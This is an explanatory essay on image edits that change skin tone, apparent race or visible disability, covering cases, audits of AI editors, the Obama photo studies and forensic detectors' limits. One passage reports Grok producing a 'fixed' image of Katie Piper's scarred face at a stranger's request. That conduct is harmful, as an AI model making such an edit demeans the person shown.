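The phone that smooths Marta's skin also affects how dark it looks. Cameras usually set exposure as if every scene were of medium brightness, so a white wall behind her can cause the phone to darken the whole photo. Her brown skin then looks darker than it does in person, and brightening the photo makes it more accurate. Brightening it too far makes it less accurate again, and eventually she no longer looks brown.

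Correcting the lighting in a photo undoes an effect of the light or the camera and implies nothing new about the person. Adding a tan usually doesn't matter either, because it stays within the range that the person's own skin covers in a year. It would matter if the person were on sick leave and a colleague added the tan to a group photo, since everyone would assume they had been to the beach. Lightening or darkening skin beyond that range changes a lifelong trait. If the change goes far enough, or if the editor also alters the person's features, viewers will place them in a different racial group.

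Changing skin tone alone can change what race a person appears to be. In *Replication of 'Bias in the Flesh'*, the social scientist Solomon Messing describes showing people a lighter or darker version of a photo of Jesse White, a Black politician. Of those who saw the darker version, 83% said he was Black, compared with 36% of those who saw the lighter one. Messing had wanted to test how darker skin affects opinions of a Black politician, but he dropped this photo because most people who saw the lighter version did not think the man was Black. There is therefore no sharp line between lightening someone's skin and changing their apparent race, and it takes less lightening to change the apparent race of a stranger than of a celebrity.

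Changing someone's apparent race isn't always insulting. Someone may be curious how she would look with her grandmother's complexion, and OpenAI has argued that refusing to add ethnic features can imply that those features are offensive. The change becomes a problem when somebody else makes it, or when viewers mistake the result for her real appearance.

### Telling a colour correction from a changed complexion

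A change in lighting affects everything in a room, but a change in complexion affects only skin, so a tester can tell them apart by comparing Marta's skin with something else under the same light, such as her white uniform. In each colour channel, the brightness a camera records is roughly the amount of light multiplied by the share the surface reflects. Dividing the value for her cheek by the value for her uniform cancels out the light.

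In the invented example below, the ward's bulbs give everything a yellow cast.

| Picture | Uniform (red, green, blue) | Cheek (red, green, blue) | Cheek ÷ uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | 200, 180, 120 | 100, 54, 24 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Colour correction | 200, 200, 200 | 100, 60, 40 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Lightened skin | 200, 180, 120 | 140, 90, 48 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 |

The correction turns the uniform white and changes the colour of her cheek, but the three ratios stay the same. Lightening her skin raises all of them.

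The test assumes that the same light reaches both surfaces, so if a cap shades Marta's face, a retoucher who lightens the shadow will raise the ratios without misrepresenting her skin tone. Ordinary image files also store brightness on a curve, which a tester has to undo before calculating the ratios. The test can't show whether the source image was accurate. The best evidence of that is the camera's original file, a few other photos of Marta in daylight, or Marta's own account.

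The brightness of a face in a single photo is almost no evidence that its skin tone was changed. *Bias in the Flesh* (Messing, Plaut and Jabon, 2017) measured eight photos of Barack Obama that an election survey had used in 2008. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (as bright as possible), the average brightness of his face ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The paper's experiment also used one photo with his skin darkened and one with it lightened, which measured 0.53 and 0.72. Ordinary variation between photos of him was thus about as large as the difference between the two edited ones.

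A change in shape is better evidence of misrepresentation than a change in colour, because light can deepen the shadow beside a nose but can't move the nostrils closer together. If the nose, eyes or hair texture changed along with the skin tone, the edit did more than correct the colour.

### Elii Emeghebo's "white twin"

Elii Emeghebo, a Nigerian-Australian model, had posed for the suit retailer Peter Jackson. About two years before he went public in mid-2026, he walked past its shop in Pitt Street, Sydney, and noticed a picture of a man who looked eerily like him. *Australian Model Accuses Brand Of Using AI To “Whitewash” His Image* (Katsha, 2026) reports that he emailed his agent about his "white twin". He later told an Australian news programme that the picture had a reshaped nose, much lighter skin and eyes, and different eyebrows and eye shape. He described the effect as "more Eurocentric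 and a lot less black".

AfroTech reports that the retailer acknowledged using "AI-assisted tools", which produced a "substantially transformed image" of Emeghebo. The retailer categorically denied doing so because of his race, and said it had paid him in full for the shoot and used his unaltered pictures as agreed. Emeghebo says his contract covered only the brand's digital channels, and that he should have been paid for the picture in the shop. AfroTech and Caldwell (2026), in *Nigerian model files lawsuit against suit company that used AI*, call the case a lawsuit, while Katsha calls it a complaint to the Australian Human Rights Commission. Katsha's description is probably more exact, since the commission handles complaints and doesn't try cases.

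The denial is about motive, and it may be sincere, since a retailer that only wanted to change the suit could have accidentally changed the face too through identity drift. But somebody then looked at the result and put it in the window. As Paloma Buhagiar Cole, a lawyer assisting Emeghebo, says, "human beings chose to use those particular images". The motive hardly affects whether the picture misrepresents him, because passers-by saw the same face either way.

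The phrase "substantially transformed" is awkward for both sides. If the edit made Emeghebo unrecognisable, nobody formed a false belief about him, and his complaint is mainly about pay and being edited out of his own work. If people could recognise him, they saw him with features he doesn't have. He described the picture as "basically you, but without your identity there", which suggests that he, at least, could recognise himself. If his account of the nose and eyes is right, a correction for bad lighting can't explain the picture.

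### Do AI editors lighten skin unprompted?

Seo and colleagues tested whether editors make changes like these without being asked. They took 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of labelled faces, choosing one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They wrote 20 instructions, none of which mentioned race, skin colour or gender. Ten gave the person a job, such as chief executive, surgeon or cleaner. The other ten suggested vulnerability, for example by placing the person near a priority seat or ageing them by thirty years.

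Three image-editing models whose weights anyone can download (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) applied every instruction to every portrait, producing 84 × 20 × 3 = 5,040 pictures. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each picture with its source image. They scored skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 for no change, and change in the person's apparent race from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Seo and colleagues counted race scores of 3 or higher as a change.

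The editors lightened skin in 62% to 71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Apparent race changed in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of those of White people. In one case, an editor instructed to show an Indian man in his fifties as a surgeon also gave him much lighter skin and a narrower nose, similar to what Emeghebo describes.

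Seo and colleagues also had 30 people score 500 of the pictures, with three people judging each. On skin tone, they saw a good deal less change than the AI judges did:

| Editor | Average from AI judges | Average from people |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Since 3 means no change, people saw only about a third as much lightening. Both columns still support the claim that these editors tend to lighten skin, but the headline percentage doesn't describe what people see. For even 62% of the human ratings to be "lighter" with an average near 3.2, the other 38% would have to average just below 2 ("slightly darker"), which would mean people rated some faces "much darker". If nobody saw any darkening and each lightened face was only slightly lighter, an average of 3.2 would mean that people saw lightening about 20% of the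 time. The true figure is probably between these two, but the average isn't enough to determine it.

Part of the gap may come from how Seo and colleagues combined the two AI judges' scores. When the scores differed by one point, they were averaged and rounded up. A picture scored 3 (no change) by one judge and 4 (slight lightening) by the other therefore counted as lighter, while one scored 3 and 2 (slight darkening) counted as unchanged. This must inflate the share of lightened pictures, but it can't easily explain the whole gap in the averages. Rounding adds only half a point to each split decision, so to produce the whole gap, the judges would have had to split on more than half of the pictures for one editor and about four-fifths for the other two.

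The AI judges' prompt also included the race label of each source portrait. This may make a judge more likely to report lighter skin when a face labeled "Black" is brightly lit. The editing instructions could also affect complexion, since a person who "appears to require ongoing medical care" might reasonably look pale.

The difference between racial groups is better supported than the overall rate. The human scores for skin tone also varied by race, by more than chance would easily explain. On changes of apparent race, the average scores from people and AI judges were close, differing by 0.10 for FLUX.2-dev and 0.03 for the other two. The 44% rate for White portraits suggests that the editors brighten everyone to some extent, or that the judges report too much brightening. Neither possibility explains why the rate is about 30 points higher for Indian and Black portraits. Part of that gap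 could exist because very pale skin has little room to get lighter.

However, the audit's 720 pictures of Black people were made from just twelve portraits, each of a different person, so a single slightly dim photo would account for 60 of them. The selection process screened out harsh lighting, which helps. But nobody measured skin colour or compared it with anything else in the frame, so the audit can't separate a lighter complexion from the flattering studio light a model might add to a portrait of a chief executive. Seo and colleagues present their rates as diagnostic evidence about three editors, and recommend measuring colour in future work.

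The researchers also tried putting a description of the person in front of the editing instruction. Gemini wrote it from the source image, covering seven features, including skin tone, nose, lips and hair. One description began, "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". With FLUX.2-dev, adding the description lowered the score for changed race by 1.48 points for Black portraits and 1.23 for Indian ones, but by only 0.06 for White ones, which had changed little without it. The editing models also followed the instructions less fully, scoring an average of 0.43 points lower out of 5.

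Those gains can't all be right as stated. They average 0.87 points across the seven groups, but FLUX.2-dev's average score before the remedy was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The figures may come from a selection of worse cases. People also saw less drift after the descriptions were added, so the remedy probably works, though it's uncertain by how much. But it is unfair to ask this of users. A White man could type "make me look like a surgeon", while Marta would first have to write a paragraph about her nose and lips. Seo and colleagues rightly say that developers should bear the burden.

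### Darkened faces in politics and the press

Complaints about darkening skin in photos are older than AI editing. In 1994, *Time* magazine put a darkened police photo of O. J. Simpson, a former football star facing a murder charge, on its cover. *Newsweek* ran the same photo unaltered that week. History News Network's *The politics of perceiving skin color* mentions the *Time* cover as an example of emphasising a public figure's blackness to his detriment.

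When an advertisement for Hillary Clinton's 2008 primary campaign showed Obama with darker skin than in the original footage, several media observers compared it to the Simpson cover, according to *electoral consequences of skin color* (2017). Chicago Booth Review's *Eye of the Beholder* (2013) notes that the campaign strongly denied having darkened him. His face was also wider than in the footage, which supports an innocent explanation. Messing and colleagues cite a suggestion from Factcheck.org that uploading the video had changed both its brightness and its proportions. A faulty upload would also have darkened and stretched everything else in the frame.

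Messing and colleagues collected 126 advertisements by the Obama and McCain campaigns from the general election that followed, containing 534 still images of the two candidates. Analysts outlined each face, and software measured the face's brightness by averaging the highest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. Of the McCain advertisements that linked Obama to crime, 86% contained at least one image from the darkest quarter of the campaign's pictures of him, compared with 30% of its other advertisements showing him.

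This is suggestive, but the result depends on the measure used. When the brightness of Obama's face was averaged across each advertisement, the difference was no longer statistically significant, because the harshest advertisements also contained some unusually light pictures. Advertisements that use more pictures also have more chances to include a dark one. Obama's own campaign used darker pictures of him, on average, than McCain's campaign did. Messing and colleagues had no source images to compare, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had edited a picture or just chosen a dark one, and they say they can't determine intentions from their data.

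To test how a darker picture affects viewers, they showed 630 people online either the lightened or the darkened photo of Obama and asked them to complete 11 word fragments, such as "L A _ _", which could become "lazy" or "lake". In the published results, people who saw the darker photo completed 36% more of the fragments with the negative stereotypes "lazy", "dirty" and "poor".

Messing later found errors in that analysis. Software meant to exclude participants outside the United States had also excluded some inside it, and including them cut the effect to about 20%. He then repeated the experiment with 3,151 people. Across all 11 words, people who saw the lighter photo gave an average of 1.30 stereotype-related answers, and those who saw the darker one gave 1.37, an increase of about 5%. With the original three words, the increase was 3% and could easily have been due to chance.

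A word game is also weak evidence of how people would vote. The darker photo had no overall effect on how competent, trustworthy or likeable people found Obama. When Messing pooled the data from all the experiments, conservatives who saw the darker photo felt about 4 points colder towards him on a "feeling thermometer", but Messing hadn't registered that analysis in advance, and the evidence for the difference is thin.

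The results from the survey photos were similar. About 2,600 people saw a photo of Obama or McCain for a split second and then rated a Chinese character as pleasant or unpleasant, on the theory that their feelings about the photo would affect the rating. Darker photos of Obama were followed by more "unpleasant" ratings. If the chance of an "unpleasant" rating were 50% after the lightest of the eight photos, it would be roughly 55% after the darkest, or 53% after adjusting for how vivid the colours were. But these were eight different photos, with different expressions and lighting, so skin tone may not have caused all of that increase.

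A single darkened picture, such as the White House's photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong, therefore probably does little to change what most viewers think. The effect might be larger for someone they have never heard of, since people already knew a lot about Obama by 2008. A small effect still doesn't make it acceptable to darken someone's face to make them look guilty.

Viewers also differ over what counts as darkened. Eugene Caruso and two colleagues asked people how well photos of a mixed-race candidate represented him, without telling them that some had been lightened or darkened. The candidate was fictional in one study and Obama in two others. People who shared the candidate's politics tended to think the lightened photos represented him better, while political opponents favoured the darkened ones. Participants in one study also judged photos of McCain, and History News Network reports that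 their politics made no difference to those judgments.

People who chose lighter photos of Obama were more likely to vote for him, but this doesn't mean that a lighter photo wins votes, because supporters may have picked pictures they liked. Choosing a photo also doesn't prove that people literally see a different colour. Politics may not be the only influence on how people perceive his skin. *Biases in the Perception of Barack Obama's Skin Tone* proposes that racial prejudice distorts white Americans' perception of it at all times, while partisanship does so mainly around elections.

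Edits to skin tone are hard to judge by eye because a viewer's sense of what the person looks like may already be biased. An opponent of Obama could sincerely call a darkened photo of him a good likeness. Comparing the edited photo with its source image is more reliable than asking a few people whether the skin looks right, and people who dislike the person may be the least reliable judges.

### Stanford's replaced student

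In September 2026, a banner in a Stanford University dining hall showed three students eating together. The university's dining department had based it on a 2024 photo, but the banner showed a Black woman in place of Billy Ramirez, a Latino biology student. *Stanford R&DE Uses AI to Race Swap Students for Advertising* (Molloy, 2026) broke the story in a student newspaper, and the university acknowledged the edit. *Stanford Receives Backlash For Replacing Latino Student In Photo* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that AI may have generated the woman.

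Replacing Ramirez with someone else is the most extreme change of apparent race, because nothing of the original person is left. For the same reason, the banner implies nothing false about his appearance. It does misrepresent the university, since a prospective student would take the picture as showing who eats together at Stanford. Ramirez has a different complaint, which would stand even if the banner had carried a label. He was at that table, and someone decided that the advertisement would work better with a person of another race in his place.

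This edit replaced a Latino man with an invented Black woman, so it was not simply the reverse of the Emeghebo edit, which apparently made a Black man look whiter. A university might say that it wanted more people to feel welcome, but an invented student is no evidence that they would be. If the dining department wanted a picture of a more varied group, it could have photographed real people.

Stanford's policy already "strictly prohibited" using AI to produce or alter images of Stanford people, according to a statement quoted in LaChance (2026), *Stanford University Under Fire for Altering Identity of Students in Photo*. The university took down the banners and promised a review, according to KQED's *Stanford AI Usage, ‘Face Swaps’ on Campus Banner Sparks National Backlash*.

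Most of the outrage was about the missing student, but the edit had also changed the two who remained. Molloy reports that AI had noticeably slimmed and altered students' faces, and Maxwell reports that the pair looked airbrushed. These smaller edits, rather than the removal, misrepresent how a real person looks. Friends of Ramirez could see at once that he was gone, but someone who had only met the other two in passing would have had no reason to doubt their faces.

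## Does adding or removing a disability demean the person shown?

Strangers also categorize people by wheelchairs, prosthetic limbs and visible differences, which are scars, marks, skin conditions or other features that make someone look unlike most people. Removing one from a photo treats the person's real appearance as something that needed correcting, and it can hide an important fact about them. Adding one uses a disability that other people live with, often to get a laugh or make money, so it can wrong people who aren't in the picture.

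### Strangers who "fix" a face

Katie Piper, a British television presenter, survived an acid attack in 2008 that damaged her face and blinded her in one eye. She has since had hundreds of operations and started a charity for people with burns and other traumatic injuries. In July 2026, she posted a screenshot of an X user's request to Grok, the AI model built into X. The user had asked it to "fix her face and show me how would she look normal" in a photo of her at an awards ceremony, and Grok had produced a picture. PinkNews' *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI* reports that people tagged Piper in the thread while debating her looks. The user apparently deleted the post after a backlash.

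Piper said she didn't need reassurance and was more worried about the same thing happening to a teenager or someone newly injured. PinkNews includes no reply about her case from xAI, Grok's developer. xAI had announced restrictions on Grok's image editing six months earlier, but they concerned real people in revealing clothing, so they wouldn't have covered a scarred face.

Probably nobody in that thread mistook the result for the real Piper, since everyone could read the request. Her complaint is about dignity. The user might reply that he only wanted to undo what her attacker did, and that doing so shows no contempt.

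A medical condition changed one side of the British presenter Nikki Lilly's face when she was six. In Mischa Smith's *I Had To Grieve My Old Appearance*, Lilly describes joining a TikTok trend in which people posted a childhood photo followed by a recent one. Strangers responded with thousands of edited versions of her face, many of which replaced the affected side with a mirror image of the other. They wrote "Look, I fixed it" and seemed to expect thanks. Lilly found it dehumanising and stayed away from social media for a while.

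Lilly has never had an adult face without the condition, so the strangers had invented one and told her it was better. Their kindness makes them less blameworthy than someone who calls her ugly, but it didn't make the pictures easier to receive. The number of pictures also mattered, because each commenter made only one, perhaps in a few seconds, while Lilly had to look at all of them.

Abuse-detection software would probably miss a comment like "Look, I fixed it", which contains no slur. According to Interface, algorithms often fail to recognise even "monster" as a slur against people with facial differences.

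### Rhiannon Morgan's newsletter photo

Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes her skin grow too fast and blister, and limits her mobility. In 2026, she saw a photo of herself in a workplace newsletter in which her skin was smooth and the redness and hard skin on her hands were gone. She remembers thinking, "I don't know who that person is." She said AI could "eradicate the hospital appointments and bullying I've been through" in seconds.

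According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange images for the newsletter, not to change how anyone looked. The design company Canva said it "does not automatically retouch photos" and was investigating, but it hasn't confirmed a cause.

Identity drift would explain the change to Morgan's photo, especially as few training photos show skin like hers. Jaymie Thomas, co-founder of AI Wales, says AI systems are more likely to reproduce patterns they have encountered often, though he was discussing BBC Wales's tests of five AI tools, not her photo. Canva's statement is consistent with this explanation, because a tool can smooth skin while redrawing it, without a separate retouching step. The statement is equally consistent with a colleague having pressed a retouch button.

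If the edit was drift, nobody expressed contempt for Morgan, but she still has a complaint. New colleagues who know her only from the newsletter would get a false idea of her, and might wonder why she needs allowances for her condition. The edit also undid something she had worked for. Four years earlier, in the BBC's *Rare skin condition leads to stares and comments from strangers*, she said she hoped awareness of visible disabilities would lead to better representation. She has also written about stigma for Changing Faces, a charity that estimates that five million people in Britain have a visible difference. In its *Rhiannon's story*, she advises others to "find your community", which is harder to do when a newsletter edits out visible differences.

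### A video that made a disabled woman stand

Removing a disability can also amount to accusing the person of faking it. Zhang Haidi, a Chinese writer and disability advocate, has been paralyzed from the waist down since she was five. In October 2025, a video spread online that appeared to show her getting up from her wheelchair at an event. Annie Lab's *False* (2026), a fact check, matched one frame to a 2012 news photo of her giving a speech in her wheelchair. Someone had probably fed that photo to an AI tool that turns still images into video.

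Rumours that Zhang was faking her disability had circulated for at least fifteen years, and the video revived them. Another post, with a picture that seemed to show her standing beside a man and a child, claimed she had been pretending for more than 60 years. Zhang called such posts "slander". She is famous enough that fact checkers could find other photos and broadcasts of the same event. Someone who receives disability benefits and has no such news coverage would find it much harder to disprove a picture like that.

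### Mocking edits and false illnesses

In December 2025, the Democratic strategist Keith Edwards posted a realistic picture of President Trump leaning on a walker, headed it "BREAKING" and wrote that it had leaked. Snopes' *Don't fall for photo showing Trump using walker* (2025) found Google's AI watermark in the picture and no evidence it was genuine. Some users took the post as a joke, while others wrote to Snopes to ask if the picture was real. Edwards had not told Snopes whether he meant it as satire.

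Dow (2026), who uses a walker, argues in *Weaponized Disability* that a walker is a tool for moving safely and has no bearing on whether someone is fit to be president. She writes that treating it as a punchline "harms far more than the target".

A false picture of illness can mislead people without mocking the person shown. Full Fact's *Fake pictures of Katie Hopkins in hospital shared online* describes three AI images of the British media personality in a hospital bed. Two gave her a large scar and the third a wound dressing, each in a different place. Many commenters seemed to believe them. Hopkins has epilepsy and has said that it has often put her in hospital, which made the pictures more plausible.

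### Down syndrome filters on stolen videos

In 2025, people began using AI to give women in existing videos the facial features of Down syndrome. In *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome*, 404 Media traced a network of Instagram accounts that took footage from real creators, replaced their faces and sent viewers to sites selling sexual content. Fabiani (2025) observed in *The disturbing TikTok trend sexualising fake Down syndrome faces using AI filters* that the clips looked at first glance like ordinary flirtatious dance videos.

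CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online* identified more than 30 such accounts on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and only a few disclosed that they used AI. The owner of an account with over 130,000 followers said, "Yeah, I make good money from it." Another claimed to be raising money for the National Down Syndrome Society (NDSS), an American advocacy group that had never heard of her.

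The women in the original footage lost control over how their work and bodies were used, though viewers formed no false beliefs about them if the new face hid who they were. Viewers did form false beliefs about people with Down syndrome, whose advocates led the complaints. Alex Bolden, who has Down syndrome and works for NDSS, had spent years building an Instagram following of 24,000. "It's not right to steal our stories just to get attention online," he said. NDSS's president, Kandi Pickard, said only people with Down syndrome should speak about what it is like to have it.

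British organisations objected just as strongly. In eNCA's *AI used to make 'fetishised' images of disabled women*, the Down's Syndrome Association calls the trend a scam that is potentially hurtful to people with the condition, and Kamran Mallick of Disability Rights UK compares it to historical freak shows. Alison Kerry of the charity Scope called similar accounts "discrimination dressed up as content" and said such AI images are built from pictures of real disabled people, often without their consent.

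The platforms removed the accounts that CBS News reported to them, but more appeared. Capital Business' *Instagram investigating AI profiles 'fetishising' disabled people* (2026) reports that the BBC sent Meta, Instagram's owner, dozens more profiles the following February. Meta said it was investigating and that it removes content that attacks people over characteristics such as disability.

Critics also object to videos that aren't sexual. AFP's *AI-generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales* (2026) describes a later wave of videos in which AI characters with Down syndrome beg viewers to buy their handbags and clay bowls. Nathan Rowe of Down Syndrome International said that these play on the idea that people with the condition need pity. The videos also take customers from real craftspeople with Down syndrome, and may lead viewers to assume that those craftspeople are AI too.

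### Is an added disability an insult?

Suppose Dan edits the ward's group photo to put Marta in a wheelchair and posts it with laughing emojis in a chat that includes Omar, a ward pharmacist who uses a wheelchair. If the ward manager deletes the picture because she thinks it is insulting to be shown in a wheelchair, she implies that looking like Omar is shameful. If she leaves it up because there is nothing wrong with using a wheelchair, Marta is still being mocked and Omar has to watch people laugh at the picture.

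The case for leaving it up is short:

1. A picture insults someone only if it shows them with something shameful.
2. Using a wheelchair isn't shameful.
3. So the picture doesn't insult Marta.

The first step is wrong because people can use a trait to express contempt even when the trait deserves none, as schoolchildren do when they use "gay" as an insult. Dow makes the same distinction when she objects to the Trump picture, since she defends the walker and condemns the joke. The manager can therefore delete Dan's picture and explain that he used wheelchair users as a punchline, and she could say this in front of Omar.

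Writing this into a rule is harder. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and its *Comment Targeting People with Down Syndrome* describes a Facebook comment that called disabled people "a different species of human" and also mocked a named person's weight. Meta first left the comment up, but later found that it broke two rules, one against dehumanising a group and one against statements that a particular person is physically inferior. Dan's picture fits neither rule well. It doesn't portray wheelchair users as less than human, and a moderator who called it a claim of physical inferiority would have to accept that a wheelchair makes someone inferior.

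Intent is the most obvious of several other ways to tell a harmful edit from a harmless one. Marta could use the same wheelchair picture in a training session about narrow doorways, and nobody would mind. Intent is less helpful when an edit removes a disability, because Lilly's commenters often meant well and Morgan's employer may not have intended any change. Intent can also be impossible to establish, as with Edwards's post.

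Realism matters to the person shown, since a crude drawing of Trump with a walker wouldn't start a rumour about his health. But an unrealistic image can still demean people who use walkers. Dow also criticises a 2024 cover of *The Economist* that showed a walker bearing the presidential seal, with the words "No Way to Run a Country". The cover showed no person and deceived nobody, but it still used a walker to stand for unfitness.

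Asking whether the picture makes a false medical claim avoids the dilemma because it treats adding and removing a disability alike. Showing Trump with a walker he doesn't use is wrong for the same reason as showing Zhang without a wheelchair she does use, and neither judgement implies that disability is shameful. The test also works well for the Hopkins pictures. It doesn't rule out Dan's joke, which nobody believes, or the edit of Piper. Some accurate pictures would also pass when they shouldn't. If Marta is hiding a hearing loss and Dan adds a hearing aid to her picture, he may have guessed the truth, but he has exposed something that was hers to disclose.

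When an edit removes a disability, whether it demeans the person shown usually depends on whether they asked for it. If Piper had wanted to see herself without scars, she could have asked Grok for the same picture without wronging anyone. The person's consent resolves fewer cases of addition, because other people may still object. If Dan put himself in the wheelchair for the same laugh, Omar would have the same complaint. Adding a disability out of private curiosity is different from doing it for a laugh. Kayla Ludlow, an American influencer with albinism (a lack of pigment in the skin, hair and eyes), told AFP that she could understand people trying out a filter, but that AI models with the condition seemed like a fetish.

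The subject's wishes should usually decide whether to remove a disability from a picture, unless the picture will also serve as evidence. Adding a disability calls for a closer look at its purpose in the picture, which is often clearer from the caption than from the image.

### How image tools depict disability

Tools asked to add a disability tend to produce a stereotype. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) tested 17 text-to-image models. It used 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled Person at a museum", and matching prompts that didn't mention disability. Each model produced 20 images per prompt, for a total of 119,680.

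Prompts for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person mostly produced wheelchairs, whichever model they used. Many of the blind people wore blindfolds, which few blind people do. To see who appeared in the pictures, Lichtenberg and colleagues had a vision-language model judge each person's age, gender and race, and then calculated a ratio:

R = share of the group in images for a disability prompt / share of the group in images with no disability mentioned

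For older white women, R was 11.4 with the word "disabled" and 19.6 with "mobility impaired". For young white women, it was 0.31 and 0.22, respectively. The large ratios are partly due to how rarely the models generate older women in ordinary pictures. If older white women made up 1% of those pictures, a ratio of 11.4 would mean they made up only about 11% of the pictures generated with "disabled".

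The researchers also scored each picture for warmth and competence by measuring whether its embedding was closer to words like "confident" and "smart" or to words like "lazy" and "ignorant". Pictures of "disabled" and "mobility impaired" people scored among the lowest on both. Showing the person doing something, such as reading a book, raised their competence score. These scores are the weakest part of the study, because the model that computed the embeddings may have learned to associate wheelchairs with incompetence. No disabled people judged the pictures. The study left out intellectual disabilities, so it has no results for Down syndrome.

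Tevissen (2024), in *Disability Representations*, found that popular image generators mostly showed disabled people as old, sad and in manual wheelchairs. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which disabled people helped write the prompts. In that evaluation, the models defaulted to showing white people and often depicted disabilities inaccurately.

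Image editors can also fail to add a requested disability. One instruction in Seo and colleagues' audit was to portray the person as a wheelchair user, but in one published example the edited picture had no wheelchair. Seo and colleagues call this "soft erasure", which they define as an edit that scores 2 or lower out of 5 for carrying out the request. The instruction also required the picture to stay centred on the face, so a close-up may have had no room for a wheelchair.

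Automatic tests may understate the problem. The AI judges' success scores averaged 4.63, 3.90 and 4.60 for the three editors, while people's scores for the same pictures averaged 3.86, 2.97 and 4.12. But those averages cover all 20 instructions, most of which had nothing to do with disability.

### Edits that a disabled person might want

If Omar asked an AI tool for a full-length portrait in front of the hospital and it showed him standing, he would have a good reason to type "put me in a wheelchair". Dan could type nearly the same words about Marta. The tool couldn't distinguish the two requests from the photos being edited, because neither shows a wheelchair. A second photo of Omar in his wheelchair would help, and the tool could copy that wheelchair, which is probably not the bulky manual kind that image generators tend to produce. A second photo would also help restore a prosthetic arm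 that a tool has replaced with a flesh one. If an unedited original exists, as it presumably does for Morgan's photo, using it is better than asking AI to invent new marks on her hands.

Someone waiting for a prosthesis might want to see how it will look. The closest test of such previews is *Localize, Don't Beautify*, which used five commercial editing systems to preview facelifts and nose surgery. A typical preview took 48 seconds and cost about five cents, so a clinic could offer several. All the faces were synthetic and depicted only eight invented people, so the results are weak evidence about real patients. A preview of a prosthetic ear should change only the ear. If the editing system also smooths the patient's skin, the patient may expect more from the prosthesis than it can deliver.

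Health campaigns sometimes have a reason to add a condition to a photo of a healthy model, such as to show readers what an early rash looks like. The model should agree to that particular condition, and a doctor or someone who has the condition should check the result. AFP found an AI-generated image of a woman whose vitiligo, which causes white patches on the skin, made her body exactly half white and half brown. It also found one of a woman with albinism driving without glasses, although many people with albinism have poor eyesight.

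If a poster quotes its model on what it is like to live with vitiligo, the campaign should hire someone who has the condition, even if a model without it consents to having her photo edited. The Vitiligo Society told AFP that presenting invented people as real members of its community is misinformation, and the edited photo would mislead readers in much the same way.

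## Why do classifiers miss small edits or misjudge them?

A reader of that poster couldn't tell that software had added the white patches. To catch such pictures automatically, a platform would have to detect that a photo had been edited and then judge whether the edit was harmful. A program that does either task is called a classifier. Doing one task well is little help with the other. Even a perfect detector would flag Marta's portrait whether the editor had repainted the wall behind her or lightened her skin, and the ability to judge harm is useless if the edit goes unnoticed.

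The difficulty also depends on what information the checker has.

| Checker | Instruction | Source image | Edited photo | Caption and audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tool, before the edit | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Rarely |
| Editing tool, after the edit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Social media platform | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary viewer | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

A classifier in an editing tool doesn't need to detect the edit, because the tool made it, but it usually has to assess harm without information about where the picture will appear. A classifier on a platform can use the caption, but it has to infer from the finished picture whether anything was changed.

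### How forensic detectors work

Older forensic software relies on regular patterns that cameras leave in photos. A camera uses neighbouring pixels to fill in the colours its sensor missed, so nearby values depend on each other predictably. Sensor noise and file compression leave patterns too. If a retoucher paints over a scar, the patterns break at that spot. *Image Manipulation Detection via Multiscale Region and Cross-Image Edge Contrastive Learning* lists other traces, such as broken edges around the altered area and inconsistent lighting, but notes that compression, resizing, blurring and noise can suppress them.

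Most photos online go through some of this processing even when no one is trying to hide an edit. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which includes many of the traces of editing. Platforms commonly compress pictures again on upload, and a screenshot redraws the picture at the screen's resolution. Tears added to a woman's cheeks stay visible through all of this, so people can still believe she was crying after the evidence of the edit is gone.

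Newer detectors are neural networks that learn from large collections of genuine and AI-made pictures, then give each new picture a score. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine photo. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

Training detectors on compressed pictures makes them much more robust to compression. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on photos that an AI model had completely redrawn. Heavy JPEG compression cut the AUC of one earlier detector from 0.98 to 0.60, but the AUC of a detector trained on compressed pictures fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

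### Scores on small edits

Detectors have more trouble with small edits than with compression. Pandolfini and colleagues tested three detectors on about 337,000 photos with AI edits and 31,000 genuine ones. The detectors had been trained only on genuine photos and wholly AI-generated pictures. When an edit covered less than 5% of the photo, all three were close to guessing. They did much better above 20%, but the best of them needed an edit covering about 65% of the photo to match its performance on wholly generated pictures. Tears painted on 400 pixels of a one-megapixel portrait cover 0.04% of it, far below the 5% level at which the detectors were close to guessing.

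Results also differed greatly between the AI models that made the edits. The table gives scores for the detector that did best overall.

| Editing model | Average share of the photo edited | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MAT | 56.4% | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 36.9% | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| Adobe Firefly | 5.5% | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 5.5% | 0.43 |

An AUC of 0.43 means the detector more often than not rated an edited photo more genuine than a real one. Firefly and FLUX.1 produce more realistic texture than the older models, but their edits in this collection were also much smaller, so the table can't show how much each factor matters.

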